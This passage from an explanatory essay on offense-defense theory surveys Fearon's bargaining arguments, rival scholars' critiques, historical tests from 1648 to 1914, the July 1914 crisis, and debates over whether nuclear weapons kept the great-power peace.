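Now suppose that stalemate is also possible, with each side keeping half, and that all three outcomes are equally likely. The expected value of war rises to

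⅓ × √1 + ⅓ × √0.5 + ⅓ × √0 ≈ 0.57.

A guaranteed share of about 0.32 of the territory is now worth as much to each side as going to war. The range of divisions that both sides prefer to war therefore runs only from 0.32 to 0.68, nearly 30% narrower than before. War has become more attractive because it is less likely to destroy the state, even though neither side has become stronger and each would still end the war with half the territory on average.

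Technology that makes wars more decisive can make governments more reluctant to start them. A ruler may risk war if defeat would mean losing a border town, but hesitate if a lost battle could bring an enemy army to the capital.

The effect depends on governments disliking risk. If they valued each piece of territory equally, war would be worth the same to them with or without the chance of stalemate. A leader who enjoyed gambling would find the decisive war more attractive. The example also leaves out the losses from fighting, which stalemates tend to increase by prolonging wars. If the chance of a long war reduced the value of war to each side by about 0.07 on the same scale, the difference would disappear and the range would again run from 0.25 to 0.75.

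Inventions that make wars more decisive may also reward surprise attacks. Steam power and better roads and supply systems allowed large armies to move farther and faster, so a state could lose everything in one campaign but could also gain more by attacking first. Fearon's theory does not determine which effect is larger, so the same invention could lead to peace in one period and war in another.

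Van Evera accepts that Fearon's argument "seems deductively sound", but objects that history offers very few examples of policymakers citing easy conquest as a reason for caution. That should count against Fearon, since leaders ought to have told each other if easy conquest discouraged them from war. But a king could fear losing his throne without linking that fear to military technology. Records of his worries about revolution or occupation would support Fearon's argument even if he never mentioned the ease of attack.

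### Can easier conquest make states better off?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe accept that greater offensive advantage makes war more likely, but argue that very high levels of it may be less harmful than moderate ones. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. If they fight, the loser disappears and the winner takes its resources and no longer needs an army, because it has no rival left.

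States are best off when defense has a large advantage, since they can keep the peace with few arms. As attacking becomes easier, they have to spend more to deter each other. Beyond a certain point, deterrence fails and war becomes the only outcome. But further increases in offensive advantage make the war smaller and shorter. If whoever attacks will probably win, a few more divisions make little difference, so states buy fewer. Each attack is also more likely to end the war.

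Conditions are worst when neither attack nor defense has much of an advantage. Extra arms then improve a state's chances the most, so states buy many of them, and their wars are long and destructive.

The cost of arming in peacetime also helps explain why a state in the model would attack. Suppose that each state has resources worth 1 a year and that the two split a further 0.2 of disputed benefits. A winner would gain an extra 0.5 a year from ruling the loser's territory but pay 0.3 a year for the war, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. If peace requires each state to spend 0.2 a year on arms, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of victory is above about 66%. If peace requires 0.4 a year, the threshold falls to about 51%, because the state has less to lose from a war that would end the arms spending.

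Their model leaves out the risk aversion in Fearon's square-root example. A state's utility equals its payoff, so a government is as willing to risk everything on a coin toss as to accept half for certain. This helps explain why the model links offensive advantage so directly to war. The benefit of conquest also depends on there being only two states, because with several great powers, the winner of one war would still need to arm against the others. The model's measure of "state welfare" counts what governments receive, not how many people die.

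Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution. They prefer strong defense to either alternative, and a peaceful federation to unification by conquest. They also note that governments have often expected a quick victory and got years of destructive fighting instead, as when Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia in 1914, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980.

### Is the balance too vague to use?

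The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the "offense-defense balance" was too vague and too hard to measure. Writers had used the term to mean several different things, including how easily states can conquer territory, what kinds of weapons they own and how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defender. A weapon can favor offense in one sense but not in another. A vulnerable nuclear missile, for example, makes conquest no easier but may give its owner's rival a strong reason to strike first.

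The theory's defenders can answer by using one definition consistently, as Glaser and Kaufmann do with their ratio. That removes the ambiguity but not the problem of measurement, on which Fearon mostly agrees with Levy. Several technologies usually change at once. In the nineteenth century, railways and better organization helped armies move, while breech-loading rifles helped soldiers hold their ground. Estimating their combined effect requires judging how much each mattered. Fearon thinks this is nearly impossible to do from the weapons alone, and proposes looking instead at whether the wars of a period were long and indecisive or short and decisive.

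Even a single weapon is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Theorists have often said that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, summarizes Keir Lieber's reply. Defenders also need mobility to reinforce threatened points and counterattack, and attackers also need firepower to break through. Even a fortress can help an aggressor, because it lets fewer troops guard one border and leaves more to send across another. The coastal guns in the earlier example would not reassure a neighbor if they freed the rest of the army to invade.

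A weapon's effect also depends on where it is used. As David Blagden points out, the German army overran France in 1940 but could not do the same to Britain across the English Channel. American technology was less useful in the jungles of Vietnam than it presumably would have been in central Europe, though thermal cameras might later have made those jungles less of an obstacle.

Glaser and Kaufmann avoid labeling weapons by asking what it would take for a particular state to conquer a particular rival. That is a reasonable way to assess, say, an invasion across a strait. But the answer may differ for every pair of states, which makes it much harder to claim that one technology raised the risk of war worldwide. In an example from Fearon, a single innovation could even favor offense for one state and defense for its rival. If a new weapon kills more civilians, a dictator may care mainly that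 the war is fought abroad, while a democracy may fight harder after its own civilians are attacked.

Van Evera counts alliances and other diplomatic arrangements as part of the offense-defense balance, because a state with reliable allies is harder to conquer. Including them makes the balance a better description of what an attacker would face, but it makes the theory less useful for judging technology, because peace produced by good diplomacy would count as evidence that defense was strong. Fearon thinks this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it.

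### New weapons and relative power

Many claims about offensive weapons are really claims about which side is stronger. People often say that tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, because Germany used them to defeat France quickly. Fearon points out that analysts of the Cold War thought defense had the advantage in central Europe, where both sides had thousands of tanks. Germany's advantage may have been that it had worked out how to use tanks before its opponents did.

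He suggests comparing how well Germany would have done as the attacker with how well it would have done if France had attacked first. If Germany's new methods would have been just as useful in defense, tanks changed the balance of power but may have had little effect on the offense-defense balance.

Even with this correction, a one-sided advantage can make war more likely. In Fearon's framework, a change in power leaves the size of the bargaining range unchanged only if other things stay the same. If Germany knew how good its tank forces were and France did not, the two would have disagreed about what a fair settlement was. A state that expects to lose its advantage soon can also have a reason to fight, but that reason is the expected change in power, not the ease of attack.

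### Does the balance cause wars or only permit them?

Blagden defends the concept of the offense-defense balance but argues that the balance is not an independent cause of war. He says states compete for political reasons, such as fear, ideology or a desire for territory, and the balance affects whether a state that already has such a reason thinks an attack is worthwhile. Talmadge gives technology a similar role in her account of escalation.

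Lieber studied Prussia's wars of 1864–71 and Germany in 1914 and 1939. He concluded that in each case leaders attacked to improve their country's position and used whatever technology was available, which he calls "technological opportunism". This is evidence against the idea that the technology of the time trapped leaders in a war they did not want. It is weaker evidence that technology had no effect, since technology may have helped create the opportunity to attack. Blagden points out that in any war that happened, at least one side found the conditions good enough to gamble on violence. Studying only wars therefore can't show how often poor conditions for attack kept the peace.

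Blagden and Van Evera disagree most about what motivates an attack. For Blagden, the incentive has to come from something other than the balance. Van Evera thinks easy conquest can create it by making governments afraid of what their neighbors might do. The first-strike example partly supports Van Evera. Two states that would both prefer peace may have no settlement they can trust, and each may attack mainly because it fears the other will. They still need a dispute or some reason for suspicion, but the weapons cause part of the fear.

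Leaders' beliefs about the balance matter more to the decision to attack than the balance itself. A government that wrongly thinks an attack will succeed may start a war that an accurate assessment would have prevented. In that case, leaders' expectations of the weapon changed the odds of war, and a study of its battlefield performance would miss that effect.

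## Have wars been more frequent when technology favored attack?

If easier conquest makes war more likely, the great powers should have fought each other more often in periods when armies could win quickly. Fearon compared two periods from Levy's list of wars and found the reverse. The great powers fought each other often between 1648 and 1789, when he thinks defense had the advantage, and rarely between 1815 and 1913, when he thinks attack did.

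| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power wars | 20 | 4 |
| Great-power wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length | 6 years | 0.4 years |
| Average battle deaths per country for each year of fighting | 6,966 | 87,083 |

The typical great-power war in the later period lasted about five months, and men died in battle roughly twelve times as fast as in the earlier period. Offense-defense theorists expect short wars and rapid battle deaths when attack is strong, but they also expect more wars.

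Small size does not seem to explain why the earlier wars were common. The average war involving a great power killed about 152,000 of the great powers' soldiers in the earlier period and about 39,000 in the later one, even though historians often describe the eighteenth century as an age of limited war.

Fearon leaves out the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars and everything from 1914 on. He uses 1789 and 1914 as boundaries because the wars that followed changed what people thought an attack could achieve. He says dividing the wars of 1792–1815 between his two periods would give much the same figures. But Levy's list counts more than a decade of fighting against Napoleon as one war, although Austria, Prussia and Russia each made peace with him and later fought him again. The count therefore understates how often war began in the years that best fit the theory.

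### Reading the balance from the wars

Fearon uses his own measure of whether each period favored attack or defense, based on how long and how decisive its wars were. This measure also partly reflects what leaders believed, because leaders tend to expect the next war to resemble the last few.

Military historians mostly agree with him about the earlier period, when war often consisted of one siege after another. Engineers such as Louis XIV's Vauban had built fortresses that could withstand artillery for months. An army that marched past one exposed its supplies, but besieging it might use up the whole season. Many soldiers were mercenaries or poor men forced into service, who deserted if their officers let them search for food unguarded. Frederick the Great thought the most a prince could gain was "some small city on the frontier" or land that would not repay the cost of the war. Napoleon's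 larger and more loyal armies could leave fortresses behind and live off the country.

The later period is harder to classify. The great powers did not fight each other between 1815 and 1853, so there are no wars from which to infer the balance. Fearon infers it instead from the fact that everyone now knew how to raise a mass army. Van Evera argues that defense recovered after 1815 because conservative governments gave up mass armies, which they feared would lead to popular government. Fearon answers that keeping armies small would only have increased the rewards for a state that raised a large one. Both arguments are reasonable, and the classification of nearly 40 of the later period's 99 years depends on which is right.

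The length of a war also depends on money, allies and aims. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866, but Bismarck stopped partly because he feared that France or Russia would intervene. The Crimean War, one of the four later wars, does not fit the pattern because it lasted more than two years and centered on a siege.

### Were rulers afraid of decisive wars?

Fearon argues that rulers became more cautious after Napoleon because losing a decisive war could cost them their power. The French Revolution had also weakened belief in the divine right of kings. Rulers now claimed to govern for the good of the nation, so a lost war could lead to a revolt.

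Fearon's evidence is that between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. After Napoleon, defeat often brought occupation, revolution or serious unrest, as in France in 1871 and Russia in 1905. Fearon also cites a study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which found that violence removed 18.8% of governments that fought a war between 1815 and 1975, during the war or within three years of its end, about twice the rate for governments at peace. The figure was 29.5% for governments that lost, and 44% for those that lost a war they had started.

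If this danger made rulers more careful to attack only when they were likely to win, attackers should have won more often. Great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800, 74% in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth. But attackers would also have won more often if attacking had simply become easier, so these figures do not show that rulers became more careful.

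Fearon also points out that France, Britain and Russia took part in the most wars after 1815, largely because they fought on the edges of their empires, where defeat did not endanger Paris, London or St. Petersburg. Germany had the most exposed borders of any great power and fought fewer than half as many wars. Van Evera considers Germany the worst offender in major European wars because Prussia or Germany started those of 1864, 1866, 1914 and 1939. Both descriptions are accurate. Exposed borders may have discouraged small wars while making German leaders more willing to risk large ones.

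Geography gives the standard theory better support. One widely used list includes 67 wars between states since 1815, and 59 of them were between neighbors or states separated by less than 150 miles of water. The theory predicts this pattern because distance makes attack harder, but neighbors also have more to quarrel about.

### The long decline in great-power war

The difference between Fearon's two periods is part of a longer trend. The strongest states fought each other about 18 times a century before 1800 and about five times a century after Napoleon. Scholars have suggested that these wars became rarer because people became less warlike, governments learned to manage disputes, or conquest came to cost more and bring in less.

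Fearon thinks the break around 1800 is too sharp for most of these explanations, which imply a gradual decline, though he makes a partial exception for learning. The historian Paul Schroeder argues that the Vienna settlement of 1815 resolved many of the disputes behind the previous century's wars. If he is right, peace could have followed Napoleon's defeat even if the new armies had made war more tempting.

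For example, political changes after 1815 might have cut the rate of great-power war from 0.14 a year to 0.02, and new military technology might then have doubled it to 0.04. The record would look the same if politics and technology had each cut the rate by almost half. Four wars in 99 years are also too few to measure the later rate precisely, because an underlying rate anywhere from about one to ten a century could plausibly have produced them.

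Even so, the comparison is evidence against a strong version of the theory. If ease of conquest had been the main influence on how often great powers fought, the nineteenth century should have been less peaceful.

### Van Evera's test

Van Evera found that the theory fits European history well. He judged whether military conditions and diplomacy together favored attack or defense in each period since the late eighteenth century, then compared those judgments with the amount of war among the great powers.

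| Period | Military conditions favored | Military conditions and diplomacy together favored | Leaders believed conditions favored | Amount of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | In between | In between | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–56 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–71 | In between | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
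| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

War follows leaders' beliefs more closely than it follows actual conditions. Van Evera concludes that both matter but that beliefs matter more.

Fearon, responding to an earlier version of this test, objected that its result depended on counting diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance. The wars of 1859–71 are an example. Van Evera thinks the military changes of those years helped both attackers and defenders. He thinks attack had the advantage because Britain had withdrawn from European affairs and Russia no longer cared to preserve the balance among the western powers. This may well explain why Bismarck could fight Austria and France one at a time, but the explanation is political.

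Military conditions alone still match the amount of war fairly well in this table. Both periods that favored attack had a lot of war, and three of the five that favored defense had little. The large exception is 1890–1918. But the military column depends partly on politics. Van Evera counts 1816–56 as defensive because governments had chosen to give up mass armies.

He describes his classifications as his own estimates, and he made them knowing when the wars had happened. His choice of periods also helps the theory. Istomin (2022) points out in *Innovation Mirage* that no great powers fought each other between 1890 and 1904, and the European ones did not until 1914. The period that includes these years counts as one of high warfare because of its last four years.

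The 1930s pose a different problem for the theory, because a belief in defense helped cause World War II. Hitler believed in attack, while British, French and Soviet leaders put more faith in defense. Van Evera acknowledges that this made them less eager to ally against Germany, which gave Hitler a better opportunity to attack.

Van Evera also tested the theory on ancient China between 722 and 221 BCE. Conscript infantry replaced chariots, siege engines improved, and armies grew to hundreds of thousands of men. Wars became more violent, and the number of independent states fell from about 200 to one. The case fits the theory, but part of the evidence is circular. Van Evera uses the falling number of states to show that conquest had become easier, yet the states disappeared in the wars he wants to explain.

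### A statistical test

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, tested the theory with statistical models of the numbers of wars and of lesser military disputes in the world over time. Such models estimate whether conflicts tend to be more frequent when attack is easier, after allowing for other possible causes. They also compared the theory with rival explanations, because its supporters had called the offense-defense balance the "master key" to war and peace. Their results cast doubt on the theory and suggested that some rival explanations had real explanatory power.

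This result is better evidence than Van Evera's table in one respect, because a model applies the same rule to every year. But if a researcher often misclassifies the balance in a period, a real effect will look smaller than it is or disappear. Models that use one balance for the whole world also ignore differences between pairs of states. The result is therefore strong evidence against the "master key" claim but weaker evidence against the idea that some weapons make some pairs of rivals likelier to fight.

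### Lieber's four technologies

Studying particular inventions avoids some of these problems. Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examines the four inventions since 1850 that he considered most important. Two supposedly helped attackers by making armies more mobile, and two supposedly helped defenders by giving them more firepower.

**Railroads** let governments move and supply much larger armies. Prussia used them to gather its forces quickly against Austria and France. In the First World War, defenders could rush troops by train to a threatened point, while attackers had to advance on foot beyond the end of their own rail lines. Lieber concluded that mobility can help either attackers or defenders.

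Rifled artillery and fast-firing small arms inflicted very heavy losses on troops who attacked good positions. But an invader could also take advantage of this. When Germany invaded France in 1870, its soldiers did much of their fighting on the defensive. They moved behind French armies and took up defensive positions, so that the French had to attack them or be surrounded. Armies also learned to reduce their losses by dispersing and taking cover.

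**Tanks** helped armies escape the deadlock of trench warfare, but Germany and the Soviet Union also used them to stop attacks. Lieber thinks that *blitzkrieg*, the German method of breaking through with massed tanks and driving deep into enemy territory, first appeared in the campaign against France in May 1940. If so, faith in that method can't explain why Hitler invaded Poland in 1939. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly was not convinced, because other historians have described years of German tank experiments between the wars.

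**Nuclear weapons** should have made the superpowers feel safe, according to the theory. Lieber found that they still competed for influence and used the risk of nuclear war to pressure each other. This is evidence about rivalry rather than war, since they never fought each other directly.

Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favors attack or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of this "have little effect on the likelihood of war". His result depends partly on what he counts as technology. He considers equipment separately from how armies use it, arguing that equipment is easier to measure and that powerful armies soon learn to use it well. Van Evera counts equipment, methods and alliances together. A general deciding whether to invade would consider all three, so Van Evera's approach is better for predicting an attack, while Lieber's is better for judging the effect of a new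 machine by itself.

### July 1914

The First World War is the strongest case for the view that weapons affect whether wars start. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia ordered a general mobilization on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, and Britain entered the war after German troops invaded Belgium.

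The quarrel was political, but military plans may have made it much harder to settle. Scholars have proposed three ways this could have happened.

Van Evera emphasizes a "cult of the offensive". Every European great power had adopted a plan to attack, and generals had persuaded governments and the public that a bold offensive would win the next war quickly. In fact, machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railroads gave defenders an enormous advantage. Van Evera thinks this mistaken belief encouraged expansion, secrecy and reckless diplomacy, and made governments less able to restrain their allies. For example, Britain and France did not want to hold Russia back because its defeat would endanger them too.

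Another explanation is the pressure to mobilize first. Armies had to call up reservists and move them to the frontier by train, so a country that started several days late might face an invasion before it was ready. Germany's position was especially difficult because it expected to fight both France and Russia. It planned to defeat France before Russia could gather its forces, so every day of Russian mobilization reduced the time available. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège almost immediately. German leaders therefore found it hard to keep negotiating once Russia had mobilized. Van Evera argues that Russia and France were themselves mobilizing preemptively.

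The pressure to mobilize explains the speed of the last few days of the 1914 crisis better than it explains the war. By the time Russia ordered general mobilization, Austria-Hungary had already attacked Serbia, and Germany had accepted the risk that Russia would intervene. Without the pressure to mobilize, diplomats would have had more time, but they would still have had to persuade Austria-Hungary to stop its attack.

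German leaders also feared that Russia would soon be too strong. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. French loans were paying for railroads toward the German border, which would let Russia gather its troops much faster. The German plan relied on Russia being slow, so these railroads threatened to make the plan useless.

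Direct evidence shows that this fear affected German policy. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war before Russia finished arming. Jagow said he had refused. But on 18 July, in the same letter in which he predicted some "blustering" in St. Petersburg, he mentioned Russia's new railroads and wrote that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany with its numbers. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, reportedly admitted later in the war that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense".

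In 2007, Lieber challenged the idea that Germany had blundered into war because of the cult of the offensive. Using German military records newly available to historians, he argued that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and knew the war would probably be long and bloody. Moltke had warned the Kaiser years before the war that it would be an exhausting struggle between whole nations. If Lieber is right, false hopes of a quick victory did not cause Germany's decision to go to war. But Germany's plan depended on defeating France within weeks, so its leaders must have thought an attack had some chance of working. They may have expected a terrible war and preferred it to a worse one in 1917.

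The political scientist Scott Sagan also questioned the "cult of the offensive" explanation, arguing in 1986 that the powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. If Russia had stayed on the defensive, Germany could have sent nearly its whole army against France.

The cult of the offensive also does not easily explain why war came in 1914. Fearon notes that faith in attack was at its height from 1890 on, yet the European great powers did not fight each other for 24 years. They settled crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911, and over the Balkans in 1908–09 and 1912–13. He suggests that leaders who believed in the offensive also believed that the loser could lose everything. These beliefs made them cautious for years but pushed them to move quickly once war seemed close. Russia's military growth explains the timing better, because it was accelerating just before 1914.

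The evidence from 1914 therefore best supports the preventive war explanation. Technology contributed to Germany's fear of Russia, because railroads determined how quickly Russia could use its large population against Germany. But the railroads were part of a broader change that also involved Russian recruits and French money. The evidence gives less support to the claim that weapons favoring attack cause war, since the weapons of 1914 favored defense.

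It is also only one case, and the theory's supporters drew many of their ideas from it. Fearon points out that a theory will naturally fit the war that inspired it.

### How often do states strike first out of fear?

Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found that the pressure to strike first has rarely been the main cause of war. Of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, it identified only three that began mainly because the attacker expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. If Lieber is right that Germany wanted war in 1914, there may have been only two.

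Reiter argued that governments often hold back from attacking first because doing so makes them look like the aggressor. When Israel learned in October 1973 that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, Prime Minister Golda Meir decided not to strike first, largely because she was afraid of losing American support. Fearon observed that by Bismarck's time governments tried hard to make the other side seem responsible for a war, which princes in the eighteenth century had hardly ever bothered to do.

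Preemption is therefore rare, but it may matter more in great-power wars than in war generally. Levy lists only ten great-power wars since 1815, and they include two of Reiter's three preemptive wars. Like the lists of motives, Reiter's count can miss disputes in which a first-strike advantage had already made a settlement harder to reach.

### Is the danger that nobody understands a new weapon?

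Istomin argues that new weapons make war more likely whether they are better for attack or defense, because nobody knows what they will do. Even a defensive weapon can be dangerous if the country that owns it thinks the weapon has made it much stronger and a rival disagrees. Istomin rejects both Van Evera's theory and the view that technology does not matter.

He describes three effects on leaders. They may disagree more about which side is stronger. They may also expect too much from their new weapons and think quality will make up for a smaller army. Because rivals usually copy or counter an invention, a state that is ahead may want to fight before it loses its lead. Larger numbers of familiar weapons create less of this uncertainty, since both sides already know roughly what those weapons can do.

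The war of 1866 is an example of such uncertainty. Prussian soldiers had a breech-loading rifle, loaded from the rear of the barrel, while Austria still relied on muzzle-loaders. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, write that breech-loaders fired three to five times as fast as older rifles and let soldiers reload lying down. Napoleon III stayed neutral partly because he expected a long war that would exhaust both sides, but Prussia won in seven weeks. He had badly misjudged the balance of power, although the new rifle was only one reason Prussia won.

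Attackers misjudge as well. Istomin cites a study by Reiter and Allan Stam in which states that started wars between 1826 and 1982 won 56 and lost 30. A loss rate of more than a third suggests that overconfidence was common, though some of those 30 may have been reasonable gambles.

Istomin claims that significant technological change preceded every large European war from the late eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, and that peace coincided with stagnation. The years from 1871 to 1914 don't fit this well, because the European great powers stayed at peace with one another while their armies quickly adopted magazine rifles, automatic machine guns and artillery that absorbed its own recoil. Russia, for example, chose a new rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years.

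Istomin criticizes offense-defense theory because Europe went from the Napoleonic Wars to a long peace without any important change in weapons. That fact also counts against his own theory, unless uncertainty about older inventions lasted until 1815 and then disappeared. He admits that significant inventions are hard to identify, and that researchers may be tempted to choose those that later proved important in a war.

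Uncertainty can also discourage war. If neither government knows whether a new weapon will work, a cautious leader on either side may prefer to settle. The bargaining account implies that the danger arises mainly when the two sides disagree, each confident that the weapon helps it. Russia and Japan were each confident of their chances in 1904, but they disagreed mostly about the quality of the Japanese army. New technology is one of many sources of such disagreements.

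A better test would fix the list of inventions in advance and then check whether wars became more common after states adopted them. Hariri and Wingender's data allow part of this test, because they record when every state adopted each of 29 land and air weapons between 1816 and 2023, but they omit warships, ballistic missiles and the methods armies used. Hariri and Wingender use the data to study how weapons spread, which side wins wars and how governments repress their own people, not how wars begin.

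## Did nuclear weapons make great-power war less likely?

Nuclear weapons are the technology most likely to have changed how often great powers go to war. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war against each other since. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, calls the period after the Second World War the longest great-power peace in 500 years. The Korean War complicates that description, because American and Chinese armies fought each other there until 1953, but China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964. Even counting from 1953, the peace has lasted 73 years, 30 years longer than the one that ended in 1914.

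### Second-strike capability

Before the twentieth century, a country could usually protect its cities by winning battles, because an enemy had to get past its army to reach them. Bombers weakened that protection, and nuclear missiles removed it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country no longer had to defeat its enemy before it could hurt it, so even a country that lost every battle could still destroy the winner's cities.

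A country has *second-strike capability* only if enough of its nuclear weapons can survive an attack for it to retaliate. Suppose a country keeps 200 missiles, each with one warhead, in silos whose locations its rival knows. If the rival aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, about eight missiles will survive. The rival might gamble that it could shoot those down, or that a country with eight missiles left would surrender.

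Now suppose the country also has one submarine at sea with 16 missiles, and the rival can't find it. The rival would face about 24 warheads, enough to destroy most of its largest cities. States can also protect their missiles by moving them on trucks or reinforcing the silos. They need to protect their leaders and communications too, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch.

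When both sides have this capability, a lead in numbers matters much less than it does with tanks. Fearon argues that this reduces what a state could gain from a sudden buildup or a surprise attack. He also finds it hard to imagine a state conquering a nuclear power as Germany conquered France in 1940. Strictly speaking, neither side can defend itself, but Jervis called the result "the equivalent of the primacy of the defense" because it makes conquest so dangerous.

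Jervis also thought that defenders have an advantage because they usually care more about keeping their territory than attackers care about taking it. Fearon is less sure how much this helps once a crisis begins, because a government that challenges a nuclear power has already shown that it is willing to take a large risk. The defender therefore can't assume that it cares more than the challenger does.

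In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that the world might be safer if more states had nuclear weapons. He expected the weapons to spread slowly, with a new state occasionally joining the seven he counted at the time.

Other strategists disliked leaving their own country exposed to attack. Herman Kahn wanted the United States to prepare to survive and win a nuclear war, while Schelling thought that building defenses could provoke one. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that they were considering different periods. A finished missile shield might make an attack pointless, but a rival might attack while the shield was being built.

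### How nuclear weapons change the bargain

The earlier example of two states disputing a territory shows how this could prevent war. State A would win 60% of the time, and a conventional war would do each side damage equal to a tenth of the territory's value. Suppose the war might become nuclear, and a nuclear exchange would do each side damage equal to 20 times the territory's value.

| Chance that the war becomes nuclear | Expected cost of war to each side | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war |
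|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| 5% | 1.10 | Any share |

If the chance of nuclear war is 5%, each state would rather give up the whole territory than fight for it, even though the dispute has not changed and state A is still as likely to win the conventional war.

The table also shows two limits of nuclear deterrence. If leaders are confident that a war will stay conventional, nuclear weapons hardly change their decision. And when both sides prefer any settlement to war, the threat of war no longer determines who gets what. Each government may instead try to frighten the other into giving way, or seize something small and expect its rival to accept the loss. Schelling described states competing this way by taking steps that could escalate beyond their control. Nuclear weapons could therefore cause more crises while making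 each one less likely to end in war.

### Would the superpowers have kept the peace anyway?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people and left both governments in control of the regions they cared about most. Soviet leaders wanted communism to spread, but they preferred revolution and subversion to a direct attack on a major power. Both sides also believed that a small war between them could easily become a large one.

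Mueller thought that American industry was a powerful deterrent even without nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and more than 12,000 combat vehicles while also fighting Germany and Japan, so Stalin knew what American factories could produce. Even if he had conquered Western Europe, he could not have stopped the United States from mobilizing and wearing him down, as it had worn down Japan after Pearl Harbor.

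Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though its leaders knew that American industry was much stronger. They hoped to win quickly and make the Americans lose the will to fight. Steward notes that weaker countries started over a third of major conflicts in the twentieth century. The prospect of a long war against a stronger economy therefore doesn't reliably deter an attack. Leaders can hope to avoid that war by winning early, but they have much less reason to hope that winning early will prevent nuclear retaliation.

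Jervis replied to Mueller that in earlier wars, even terrible ones, a country could protect itself by winning. But a nuclear war could destroy both countries within hours, leaving leaders little time to recognize a mistake and stop.

In his best-known comparison, Mueller likens a conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor and a nuclear one to jumping from the fiftieth. The higher jump is more frightening, but a reasonably happy person will not choose either. The comparison works for a government deciding whether to start a world war on purpose. In a crisis, though, governments usually decide how much *risk* of war to accept, and that depends on how bad the war would be. Suppose a government will accept an expected loss of up to 1% of what the country has. It could then accept a 5% chance of a war that would destroy a fifth of the country, but only about a 1% chance of one that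 would destroy nine-tenths.

Mueller accepts that nuclear weapons probably make escalation less likely in extreme cases, such as a crisis over Central Europe or the rise of another leader like Hitler. He calls this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity" and thinks the superpowers never came close to needing it. But great-power wars are rare, and they often grow out of unusual crises or leaders. If nuclear weapons help in those cases, they may greatly reduce the chance of war even though they make no difference in most years. Mueller (2018) still rejected the claim that nuclear weapons had transformed international politics.

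Mueller's stronger argument is the peace between countries without nuclear weapons. Apart from a few brief exceptions, such as the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Falklands War of 1982, the world's 48 richest countries had not fought each other since 1945. Nuclear weapons probably had little to do with the peace between Spain and Italy. Mueller thinks countries have gradually lost interest in war, beginning with the Netherlands, which gave up competing as a great power in 1713, and Sweden, which did so in 1721.

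This is good evidence that things other than nuclear weapons can produce peace, but weaker evidence that they did so between the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals with large armies facing each other in Germany. Many of the peaceful European countries were also allies under American protection, so even their peace may have depended partly on nuclear weapons.

### Other explanations for the peace

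Waltz himself had another explanation, *bipolarity*, a world with two powers much stronger than all the others. Each superpower could rely mainly on its own strength and concentrate on one rival, which left fewer chances to misjudge who would fight on whose side. Bipolarity may have helped prevent war during the Cold War, but it can't explain the absence of great-power war in the 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed.

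Trade could help explain why the United States and China have avoided war in recent decades, since they trade heavily and a war would be very costly for both economies. But it doesn't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war, because they traded little. Nor did trade prevent war in 1914 between Britain and Germany, which were important trading partners.

Memories of the Second World War could explain the caution of leaders who had lived through it, such as Eisenhower and Khrushchev, but they are a less convincing explanation for the caution of leaders born later. Governments have also come to treat conquest as illegitimate, a principle they wrote into the United Nations Charter in 1945. This norm may have discouraged war, but it may also have lasted partly because nuclear weapons made conquering a great power dangerous.

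None of these conditions covers the whole period as well as nuclear weapons do. This supports the nuclear explanation but does not settle the question, because different causes could have kept the peace at different times. Bipolarity and memories of the war might have mattered most in the 1950s, and trade might have mattered more in the 2000s.

### How long must a peace last to count as a change?

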